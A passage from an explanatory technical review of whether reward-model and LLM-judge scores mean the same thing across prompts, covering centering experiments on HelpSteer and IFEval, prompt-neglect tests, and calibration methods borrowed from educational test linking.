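On HelpSteer, such changes usually made the selection worse. Centering lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models.

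| Reward model | Training data | Average with raw scores | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced | Average of responses added | Average of responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
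| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The change equals the share of the selection that centering replaced, multiplied by the difference between the responses added and those dropped. For Skywork-Reward-V2, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centering doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt, so the whole loss comes from taking the wrong number of responses from each prompt. After centering, the selections contained 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

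The two largest losses belong to reward models that learned from pairs, so offsets that the training loss left free still contained useful information.

Noise in the reference averages doesn't seem to explain the result. In a separate test, the researchers centered each score on the scores of the other rated responses to the same prompt. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points with one response as the baseline, 0.14 to 0.21 with three, and 0.10 to 0.17 when extrapolated to an unlimited number. The size of the loss does depend on the references. It was only 0.02 points for DPA when all the references came from a third language model.

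Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. The researchers used the ratings on half of the prompts to choose how much to subtract, then tested the result on the other half. The best amount was zero in every case but one. They also fitted predictors of helpfulness that could weigh the raw score and the reference average separately, and these selected about equally good responses.

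One of these predictors used only prompt-level information, so it couldn't distinguish between responses to the same prompt. It still selected sets that averaged 3.02 to 3.15, well above the 2.83 average for random selection. It did better than centered scores alone for both Skywork models.

### Other tasks and other scorers

Because HelpSteer's ratings reflect one annotator's opinion of each response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the test on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. For all six reward models, centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed all their instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. All six responses passed on 218 of the prompts and all six failed on 54, so pass rates do vary between prompts, and the raw scores captured some of that variation.

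The effect was smaller for news article summaries, which were judged by how much of the important content they included. Centering lowered this measure for five of the six reward models, and the decrease was statistically clear for four. ArmoRM's selection was essentially unchanged.

The researchers also retested WildReward, a reward model trained on signs of user satisfaction so that its scores would be comparable across queries. The HelpSteer responses selected using its raw scores averaged 3.24, and centering the scores lowered that average by 0.17 points. Both figures are within the range of the six ordinary reward models, so WildReward's training brought no visible advantage on this test.

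Two commercial LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results. The responses they selected averaged 3.23 and 3.26, and centering lowered these averages by 0.10 and 0.22. Centering therefore also removes information from the scores of models trained without a reward-model loss.

Raw scores still leave much room for improvement. Keeping each scorer's order within prompts but taking the best possible number of responses from each prompt would have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Also correcting the order within prompts would have added at most 0.055 points. These figures somewhat overstate the possible improvement because they treat each single-annotator rating as correct, but they show that most of the remaining error is between prompts.

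### Training with and without prompt averages

If the differences between prompts are useful, training on them directly should improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with ratings instead of pairs. For several responses to one prompt, let each error *e* be the reward minus the human rating. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

average of *e*² = average of (*e* − *ē*)² + *ē*²

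where *ē* is the average error. The first part depends only on how the responses to the prompt differ from one another. The second part is the squared difference between the prompt's average reward and its average rating.

The researchers trained three versions of the same model. The first used the full loss, with the correct average rating for each prompt. The second used shuffled averages, so each prompt got the average of some other prompt. The third omitted the part of the loss that uses averages. Suppose people rate two responses 4 and 2, and the model scores them 3 and 1. The loss without averages is zero, because the gap between the scores is right. The full loss is 1, so training pushes both scores up. If shuffling gives this prompt an average of 2, the loss is zero again and training leaves the scores too low.

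The researchers trained models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. They trained every version five times and tested it on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping 30 percent of the responses. Random selection would average 2.85.

| Model size | Prompt averages in training | Average helpfulness of selection | Within-prompt pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
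| 1.7 billion | Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | None | 3.20 | 74.2% |

Correct averages improved the selection by about 0.1 points at both sizes in all five training runs. The version without averages was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but it selected worse responses than the version with correct averages. A developer who chose between these models by their within-prompt accuracy would pick the wrong one for filtering a dataset. Overall agreement with human ratings has the opposite weakness, since it can be high for a judge that chooses poorly among responses to one prompt.

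Choosing by the wrong measure did less harm among existing scorers. In a comparison of nine, picking the one that made the best selections on half of the prompts, instead of the one with the best within-prompt accuracy, raised average helpfulness on the other half by 0.04 points. The gain disappeared when prompts whose four responses had identical ratings were excluded.

A second experiment used pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 for training and the original HelpSteer pool for testing. At the larger size, a model trained on ratings with correct averages selected responses that averaged 3.22, compared with 3.04 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs with the same amount of tuning. Their within-prompt accuracies were much closer, at 68.1 and 66.8 percent.

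This second experiment also provides some of the most direct evidence that a partly shared scale can emerge without being a training target. The researchers retrained the version without averages and then centered its scores. Its selection result fell from 3.18 to 3.02, compared with 2.83 for random selection. Differences between prompts therefore accounted for nearly half of its advantage over chance, even though nothing in its loss concerned them.

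### Scores vary more between prompts than ratings do

A pattern that helps on average may still contain a lot of error. One way to look for that error is to compare how much scores and human ratings vary from prompt to prompt. The between-prompt share is the fraction of total variation that is between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share would be 1 if scores differed between prompts but were identical for all responses to the same prompt.

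On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for a share of 0.34 to 0.64 of the variation in scores from the six reward models, and 0.46 and 0.50 for the two commercial judges. For human ratings of the same responses, the estimate was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, so people saw no consistent difference in quality between prompts.

The contrast was smaller on the original HelpSteer, where eighteen scorers had shares of 0.45 to 0.65 and human ratings had a share of 0.26. Part of this difference comes from noise in the human ratings, because a single annotator's random errors make responses to the same prompt look more different than they are. Correcting for this noise would raise the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the annotators were.

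Such a correction can't raise a share of zero, so HelpSteer2 remains a problem for the view. The rating procedure may be partly responsible for the zero. Annotators rated the two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt in sequence, while HelpSteer's ratings were independent. Seeing both responses may have led annotators to push the ratings apart, which would fit the slight negative correlation (−0.08) between the two ratings for a prompt. The collections also differ in their annotators and in the models that wrote the responses, so the cause is uncertain.

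A high share isn't necessarily an error, because the differences between prompts could be real. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the scores over half of each prompt's responses and the human ratings over the other half, and the two averages correlated at 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close to what the noise in the data allows. On HelpSteer2 the same test gave correlations near zero, as it must when the ratings contain no stable differences between prompts.

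Some of the extra variation is clearly unwanted. When the researchers split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a longer and a shorter half, every model scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, though the human ratings barely differed. A filter based on these scores would discard too many responses to long prompts.

Even on HelpSteer2, removing the differences between prompts did not improve the selection. Of the responses selected by raw score, 21 to 27 percent had a lower human rating than the other response to the same prompt. Subtracting the other response's score reduced this to between 10 and 18 percent for the six reward models, but the average rating of the selection stayed about the same for the two Skywork models and fell by 0.13 to 0.24 points for the other four. A single response is a noisy baseline, which may have hidden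 a benefit.

A fixed threshold also gives a mixed result. Most of the reward models passed far more responses on HelpSteer2 than on HelpSteer, but the responses that passed had about the same average helpfulness (3.19 to 3.39, compared with 3.17 to 3.38). The threshold therefore kept some of its meaning across the two datasets, though the averages are only roughly comparable because the annotators changed.

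Because the shares are large, the difference between two prompts' scores can't be treated as entirely a difference in quality. But the large shares don't undermine the finding that raw scores selected better responses than centered scores did on HelpSteer and IFEval.

### Scorers that barely use the prompt

A more serious concern is that reward scores may depend too little on the prompt. If a model's scores didn't depend on the prompt at all, they would have no prompt-dependent offsets and would all lie on a single scale. But that scale would measure something like fluency or polish rather than how well the response answers the question. Some of the apparent agreement across prompts might arise this way.

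Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, found signs that a highly ranked reward model neglects the prompt. They took pairs of responses from its training data and replaced the prompts with randomly chosen ones. The gap between the two scores in each pair stayed close to its original value, even though the responses no longer answered the prompt. They explain that Bradley-Terry training permits this because each pair of responses usually appears only once in the data, so the model can learn which one is preferred from the responses alone.

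Reward models for mathematics show a related weakness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and had reward models score the solution alone. When a small reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 66.5 percent with the question and 66.1 percent without it. The language model that wrote the solutions scored 64.4 percent without any selection, so removing the question took away only a small part of the gain from selection. These reward models learn from labels that mark a solution as correct or incorrect, so neglect of the question isn't limited to models trained on pairs.

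Xu and colleagues found that scores changed more when they replaced the question with another one or changed its numbers than when they removed it. A full solution often reveals what the question was, so a scorer can do well without the question and still detect a mismatch when given one that doesn't fit the solution.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to score each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt and under four random ones. The wrong prompts lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. For 88 to 99 percent of responses, the right prompt gave the highest of the five scores, compared with 20 percent by chance. The penalties remained large when the wrong prompts were on similar topics.

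These results are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, who looked at gaps between scores. If a wrong prompt lowers both scores by 2 points, the gap stays the same, just as it would if the model had ignored the prompt. The studies tested different models, so this may not be the full explanation. But a stable gap doesn't prove that a model ignores the prompt, because much of the prompt's influence may be in the offset shared by both scores.

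In a test that bears more directly on selection, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one generic instruction. Scores still varied a lot between one prompt's responses and another's, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful part of the variation depended on the real prompt. Neglect of the prompt is still a reason to distrust particular reward models, especially for mathematics, but it can't explain why these models' raw scores were informative on HelpSteer.

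### Whether better selection leads to a better model

Developers filter data to train on it, so a higher average rating matters only if it improves the trained model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a pool of training data once by raw scores and once by centered scores, keeping 30 percent each time. Slightly less than half of each selection also appeared in the other. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection using direct preference optimization. LLM judges did not prefer either model over the other.

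The test was too weak to show that the choice of filter doesn't matter. Both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had no measurable effect on quality. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the experiment, when the two answers swapped places, one judge kept the same verdict on only 22 to 27 percent of prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent. So far, raw scores have shown an advantage only in the ratings of the selected responses, and nobody has shown that it carries over to a model trained on them.

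## The view that a shared scale has to be built

Raw scores can carry useful information across prompts, but they also contain errors. On a third view, developers have to build a shared scale instead of relying on whatever scale emerges from training. Two scores are comparable only if something common to both contexts links them, such as a rating scale that annotators apply to every prompt or a question that the judge answers about every response.

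### Linking in educational testing

Exam boards have long had the same problem. Suppose one group of students averages 60 points on a test in March, and another group averages 70 on a different version in May. The averages alone can't show whether the May version was easier or the May students were better.

The usual solution, which testing specialists call linking, is to put some of the same questions in both versions and compare how the two groups do on them. If both groups get 65 percent of the shared questions right, they are about equally able, so the May version is probably about 10 points easier. If the May group does better on the shared questions, at least part of its lead is due to greater ability.

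Equipercentile matching instead compares whole distributions, treating a score on one version as equal to the score at the same percentile on the other. If half of the students score below 60 in March and half score below 70 in May, a 60 in March counts as a 70 in May. This is fair only if the two groups are equally able, for instance because the board assigned the versions at random. Otherwise the matching removes real differences between the groups, just as subtracting each prompt's average removes real differences between prompts.

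Item response theory, a family of statistical models from the same field, works with individual questions. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(γ × (θ − δ))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and γ is its discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. The higher the discrimination, the more steeply that chance rises with ability. Each question has one difficulty and one discrimination for everybody, so people who took different versions end up on the same ability scale.

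The link fails if a shared question doesn't work the same way in every group. A question about cricket may be harder for American students than for equally able Indian students. If it is one of the shared questions, the board will underestimate the American students' ability and conclude their version of the test was easier than it was. Testing specialists call this differential item functioning, and they check shared questions for it before relying on them.

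### Training on absolute labels

The simplest shared scale is a rating scale whose points have fixed meanings. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. If they applied these definitions consistently, a 3 means the same on every prompt. A reward model can learn the scale by regression, which minimizes the squared difference between its score and the rating, so a prompt's scores can't be shifted by an arbitrary constant without affecting the loss.

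Regression treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the ratings only show an order. Ordinal regression drops that assumption. In the common version described by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the model gives each response a score *s* and also learns thresholds that divide the range of scores into rating levels. If *t* is the threshold above level *k*, then

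P(rating is *k* or lower) = σ(*t* − *s*)

Suppose there are four levels, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 3. A response with a score of 1 then has a 12 percent chance of the lowest rating, 15 percent of the second, 61 percent of the third and 12 percent of the highest. Adding 1 to its score would make the two lowest ratings less likely and the highest more likely, and since every prompt has the same thresholds, the ratings determine the offset.

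Ordinal regression puts rewards for different prompts on a shared scale only if the labels are suitable. Afsharrad and colleagues use labels that compare two responses to the same prompt, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their model applies ordinal regression to the difference between the two rewards, so any offset that the prompt adds to both rewards cancels, as it does in Bradley-Terry training.

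Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, got absolute labels from users' reactions instead of paid annotators. They started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, and had another model classify the user's message after each response. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, about 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. They therefore counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval and discarded the messages that remained unclear. This left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4, for rejection, correction, engagement and explicit satisfaction.

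WildReward estimates the probabilities that a label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For each of these three levels *k*, the loss includes

−log P(*y* > *k*) if the label is above *k*, and −log(1 − P(*y* > *k*)) if it is not

The score is the expected label:

*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. The loss is 0.69 if the actual label is 3, and 3.73 if it is 1.

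To test whether these scores were comparable across queries, Peng and colleagues sorted the users' reactions in 948 held-out conversations into positive and negative. They then measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction. The two responses could come from different conversations, so score offsets between conversations affected the result. WildReward did better than several reward models trained on pairs.

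However, the test favored WildReward because the test labels came from the same collection and classification process as its training data, while the other models had learned from different people's preferences. WildReward may have won because it had learned what WildChat users react to, rather than because ordinal regression gave it a better scale. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retested it on HelpSteer, it had no visible advantage over ordinary reward models.

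*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of label more cleanly. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt, then chose the better one and indicated how much better it was. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on either the ratings or the preferences and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on the preferences scored 92.7. Training the regression model further on the preferences raised its score to 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment of the model's weights.

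The kind of label therefore made almost no difference to ranking within a prompt, but it did affect the scale. The regression model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the ratings, so Wang and colleagues recommend regression for filtering data with a fixed threshold. They advise comparing Bradley-Terry scores only among responses to the same prompt. Their best model began as a regression model, but after the preference training and the adjustment, its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. The later training had no term to preserve the original scale.

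RewardBench can't show whether a score of 3 from the regression model means the same thing on every prompt. The helpfulness ratings are also coarse, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of cases where two responses had the same rating.

### Linking through shared criteria

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine the fine distinctions of comparisons with the common scale of absolute judgments. They apply the method to search, where queries correspond to prompts and retrieved documents to responses. In an educational test, the documents would be the test-takers and the criteria would be the shared questions.

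The method starts with a separate tournament for each query. An LLM judge reads the documents in groups of ten and scores each one from −5 to 5. The method uses only the score differences within each group, converting them into preference probabilities and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these. This puts up to 150 documents in a detailed order, but each query's scores still have their own offset and scale.

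The judge then answers five yes/no questions about each document several times, with different documents alongside it each time. The table shows how hard the criteria were with the largest judge in two collections of search tasks, NanoBEIR and BRIGHT. BRIGHT's tasks require more reasoning.

| Criterion | Discrimination, NanoBEIR | Difficulty, NanoBEIR | Difficulty, BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic clearly matches the query | 1.17 | −2.57 | −3.22 |
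| The document has specific, useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 | −1.83 |
| It discusses the exact entity or detail in the query | 0.94 | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| It directly answers the main question | 1.16 | 0.71 | 1.85 |
| It covers the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 2.50 |

These answers alone would leave many documents tied, and the tournament separates them. If every document that meets a hard criterion also meets the easier ones, only six results are possible, so at least 25 of 150 documents must have the same result.

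The last step combines the two kinds of judgment. For a document with tournament score *b* on query *j*, the probability of meeting a criterion is

P(yes) = σ(γ × (τ*ⱼ* × *b* + α*ⱼ* − δ))

Each criterion's discrimination γ and difficulty δ are the same for all queries, while each query has its own scale factor τ*ⱼ* and offset α*ⱼ*. The method fits all these values to the judge's yes/no answers, with a mild pull towards moderate values. It sets the average difficulty to 0 and the average discrimination to 1, because otherwise the whole scale could shift or stretch without changing any probability. A document's calibrated score is τ*ⱼ* × *b* + α*ⱼ*. The scale factor is always positive, so calibration never changes the order of documents within a query.

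The running example shows how the criteria determine the two corrections. Suppose the judge finds that the responses to prompt A (tournament scores 3.0 and 1.0) directly answer the question 30 and 4 percent of the time, and the responses to prompt B (scores 2.0 and 1.5) do so 58 and 30 percent of the time. The criterion "directly answers the question" has a discrimination of 1.16 and a difficulty of 0.71. The stronger response to A has a pass rate of 30 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.85. Dividing by 1.16 and adding 0.71 gives a calibrated score of about 0. The same calculation gives about −2 for the weaker response to A, and about 1 and 0 for the responses to B.

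On prompt A, the correction has to turn 3.0 into 0 and 1.0 into −2, so the scale factor is 1 and the offset is −3. On prompt B, it has to turn 2.0 into 1 and 1.5 into 0, so the scale factor is 2 and the offset is −3. The response with the highest raw score now ties with the weaker response to B, at 0. The real method estimates each query's scale factor and offset from all five criteria and many documents, so it depends much less on any one answer.

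On NanoBEIR, the scale factors ranged from 0.86 at the 5th percentile to 2.72 at the 95th. The same gap between tournament scores could therefore represent a difference in relevance about three times as large on one query as on another, though some of this spread is estimation error.

Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against grades that 46 annotators gave to 2,268 documents for 292 queries. The annotators saw neither the scores nor the existing relevance labels. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 with raw tournament scores to 0.795 after calibration.

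The researchers also pooled the documents in each collection and compared calibration with a simpler correction that subtracts the average of each query's scores and divides by their standard deviation. The third collection, ViDoRe v3, contains business, government and educational documents.

| Score | Correlation with human grades, NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
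| Standardized within each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated with the criteria | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

Standardizing the scores was worse than leaving them unchanged in all three collections. Like centering, it removes real differences between queries, which the shared criteria can preserve.

The calibration requires many judgments but no human labels. On NanoBEIR, each query took 216 calls to the judge for the tournament and 100 for the criteria. A reduced version cost $3.72 per query on a different collection, and halving the number of judgments there barely changed the ranking of search systems. Adding a document requires new judgments and a new fit, which can shift the earlier scores, and scores from separate fits are not comparable.

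### Adjusting the scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge as it is and correct its scores with a sample of responses that people have rated. Here the human ratings are the common standard. (Putting rated examples in the judge's prompt is a different use of anchors, because it changes how the judge scores.)

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapt equipercentile matching to LLM judges. If *F* is the fraction of the judge's scores at or below a given score, and *H* is the same fraction for human ratings, the corrected version of a judge score *j* is

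*g*(*j*) = *H*⁻¹(*F*(*j*))

The method finds the percentile of the judge's score and replaces the score with the human rating at that percentile. Suppose the judge gives 20 percent of the sample a 3, 50 percent a 4 and 30 percent a 5, while people give 20 percent a 2, 50 percent a 3 and 30 percent a 5. A 3 from the judge then becomes a 2, a 4 becomes a 3, and a 5 stays a 5. A single offset and scale factor could not make this correction, because the gap between the top two scores doubles while the gap below it stays the same. People and the judge rate the same responses, so the responses behind the two sets of scores are equally good.

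The researchers tested 17 correction methods on five datasets with four judges, fitting them on up to 70 percent of the human-rated responses and testing them on the rest. Fourteen methods improved significantly on the raw scores, and quantile matching ranked best overall. But the typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction.

When responses share one correction, quantile matching never puts a lower score above a higher one, so it can't move the 2.0 on prompt B above the 3.0 on prompt A. It can make a fixed threshold correspond better to a human rating, but it can't remove an offset that differs between the two prompts. Subasic and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each dataset, judge and rated quality. This can align one dataset with another, but prompts within a dataset still share a correction.

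A correction that treats prompts differently needs more information than the score. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) fits a regression to human feedback using both an LLM judge's score and its written explanation, so two responses that the judge gives a 4 can get different corrected scores. The method works with limited human feedback and leaves the judge unchanged. On four datasets, it consistently improved on the original judges by the measures it was trained to optimize and was competitive with a larger judge.

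*PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) gets the extra information by having the judge score the same response again under slightly different instructions. These counterfactual probes tell the judge to give some attribute, such as coverage or length, more or less weight than usual. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a news summary a 6. It lowers the score to 5 when told to give more weight to how much of the article the summary covers, and raises it to 7 when told to give coverage less weight.

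PRISM turns these into two changes, 5 − 6 = −1 and 6 − 7 = −1. It then uses human ratings to estimate how much of each change to subtract from the original score. If both coefficients were 0.3, the corrected score would be 6 − 0.3 × (−1) − 0.3 × (−1) = 6.6. The summary's score rises because, with these coefficients, the judge gives coverage more weight than people do. The coefficients come from ridge regression, which penalizes large values to avoid extreme corrections when there are few ratings.

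Yamamoto and Kuroki tested two judges, a specialized scoring model called Jev and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and 11 stories for each of 96 writing prompts. They trained on four fifths of the articles or prompts and tested on the rest. For summaries, PRISM raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.654 to 0.705 for Jev and from 0.693 to 0.706 for Sol. For stories, it raised the correlation from 0.459 to 0.599 for Jev and from 0.462 to 0.546 for Sol. In three of these four cases, methods that score explicit criteria did better than PRISM.

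PRISM also takes many judge calls, since a set of 14 attributes needs 28 probes per response. Its corrections depend on the individual response, so they could remove differences between prompts. The experiments don't test this, because they measure the correlation separately for each article or writing prompt and subtract that article's or prompt's average before fitting the correction.

### When a criterion is harder for some prompts

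Like a shared exam question, a shared criterion has to work the same way everywhere. Suppose the judge is stricter on one query, which adds an amount *m* to the difficulty of every criterion. The formula for the pass rate then gives

σ(γ × [τ*ⱼ* × *b* + α*ⱼ* − (δ + *m*)]) = σ(γ × [τ*ⱼ* × *b* + (α*ⱼ* − *m*) − δ])

Greater strictness and a lower offset produce exactly the same answers, so the method would lower the scores of all this query's documents by *m*, as if they were worse. Collecting more answers from the same judge wouldn't help. The offset is again free unless we assume that the criteria are equally hard for every query.

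When one criterion is harder for some queries and the others stay the same, the difference is easier to detect, because no single offset fits all five criteria. The difficulties that Schmidt and colleagues report differ in this way between collections, and shifting or stretching the whole scale can't remove the difference. On NanoBEIR, the step from a direct answer to coverage in depth is 3.41 points, more than three times the step before it. On BRIGHT, it is 0.65 points, about half the step before it.

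On TREC-DL, a collection of web searches, discussing the exact entity in the query was easier than providing useful information, but on NanoBEIR and BRIGHT it was harder. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, scored all three collections, and its scores showed the same reversal, so a change of judge can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers fitted each collection separately, so these differences don't distort scores within BRIGHT or within NanoBEIR. But NanoBEIR itself combines 13 datasets with different purposes. In some, the searcher wants an answer, while in another they want duplicates of a question. A duplicate question may be the right result without answering anything, so the criterion about direct answers could underrate it.

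To check whether the criteria transfer, the researchers estimated their difficulties and discriminations on all but one of the NanoBEIR datasets. They then fixed these values and estimated only each query's offset and scale factor on the remaining dataset. The prediction loss for the judge's answers was 60.6 percent lower than when they predicted each criterion's average pass rate. But that baseline ignores the document and the query, so much of the improvement may come from the tournament scores and the new offsets. Comparing the fixed values with values estimated on the remaining dataset would show more directly how much the criteria's difficulty had changed.

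### When human labels shift

Absolute labels have the same weakness if people use them differently in different contexts. Users often object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so a response that a user rejects in WildChat can still be a good one. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, or 0.3 percent of the training data. When they trained the smaller version of WildReward without this correction, its accuracy on pairs where the refusal was the right choice fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, accuracy rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent. With the uncorrected labels, the model had learned to score answers above refusals almost regardless of the request.

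Paid annotators' standards may shift too. HelpSteer2's annotators, for instance, saw both responses to a prompt. If they sometimes used a 3 to mean "the better of these two" instead of "mostly helpful", a model trained by regression on their ratings would reproduce that shift. Its scores would also match new ratings collected the same way, so collecting more would not reveal the problem.

The human check of Rubric-Calibrated Preferences has a related limitation, because the annotators answered questions that the researchers had modeled on the criteria. A criterion that misjudges some queries could therefore mislead both the judge and the annotators. TREC-DL provides a more independent standard, since assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had graded its passages years earlier, under their own guidelines. Calibration raised the correlation with their grades by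 0.031 for the 2019 queries, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and by 0.054 for the 2020 queries. With the researchers' own annotators, the correlation rose by 0.067 to 0.190. The TREC-DL test also used a different judge and different queries, so the wording of the questions may not explain the whole difference.

### Testing a scale on new prompts

To show that a shared scale holds in new contexts, a developer would have to finalize it, then apply it to kinds of prompts not used to build it. The same people should rate responses to the old and new prompts, one response at a time, using a standard that doesn't repeat the wording of the criteria. If the scale holds, responses with the same score will get the same average rating for every kind of prompt. If responses that score 3 get an average rating of 3.0 on general questions but 2.4 on legal ones, the scale scores those legal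 answers 0.6 rating points too high.

Such a test doesn't need to be very large. If ratings at a given score have a standard deviation of 1, then 100 independent ratings of each kind give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.28 points for the difference between them, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.6 but not one of 0.1. The developer would also need to repeat the comparison at several scores, since a scale factor can leave the middle of the scale correct while distorting both ends.

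A method can be accurate on average and still be wrong on individual prompts, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Schmidt and colleagues compared their method with a simpler formula that converts raw tournament scores into pass rates in the same way for every query. When all queries in ViDoRe v3 were pooled, both were well calibrated, with average gaps between predicted and actual pass rates of 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Yet the full method predicted the judge's answers better on 94.9 percent of individual queries. A developer who looked only at the pooled results would have seen no reason to correct each query's scores separately.

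The choice of held-out data also matters, because a random sample of responses may contain only the kinds of prompt found in the training data, in which case it can't show how the scale behaves on a new kind. Schmidt and colleagues left out whole datasets, but they re-estimated the offset and scale factor for every new query and used the judge's own answers to measure success. Comparing human ratings of those datasets with scores based on the fixed criteria would test the link itself.

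## Does a response keep its score when the judge's instructions are reworded?

A judge's scores can shift when its instructions are reworded, even if the prompt, the response and the criteria stay the same. A team might list a rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, or ask for letter grades instead of numbers. Neither change affects what counts as a good response, so every response should keep its score.

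If the team uses the new wording for every response, the change matters only if it reorders the responses' scores. If the team switches wording halfway through a batch, offsets and scale factors matter too, although calibration can correct those.

### Rubric order and score labels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score the same responses with several versions of one prompt. The standard version listed the score levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed the levels in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). Another version added a reference answer, which is an example response labeled with its score.

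To assess stability, the researchers measured how many scores differed from those under the standard version, and by how many points. To assess accuracy, they correlated the scores with human ratings on two benchmarks and with GPT-4.1's scores on two others. They also recorded how often each judge gave each score.

The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a collection of 2,780 responses with human ratings.

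| Judge | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer added (score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

With descending order, GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.29 points on average, counting unchanged scores as zero. The 24 percent that changed moved by an average of 1.2 points (0.29 / 0.24), so most of them moved by a single point.

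The 0.29 figure counts increases and decreases alike. If every change had been upward, the new wording would have an offset of 0.29, but if half had been downward, the offset would be about zero. Li and colleagues found that changing the order or the labels left the overall distribution of scores much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. An offset or a scale factor would have altered that distribution, so the upward and downward changes must have largely canceled. Most of the changes therefore look like reordering of the responses or random variation, which calibration can't correct.

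The correlations with human ratings changed less than the individual scores. An offset or scale factor common to all responses would leave the correlations unchanged. GPT-4o's rank correlation on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the other orders and labels. Qwen3-8B's correlation varied more. On Vicuna Bench, which has only 320 responses, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.664 to 0.550 with descending order and 0.514 with random order.

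Li and colleagues suggest trying descending order or unusual labels, because these sometimes raised the correlations. The gains were mostly small, though, and depended on the judge. Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514.

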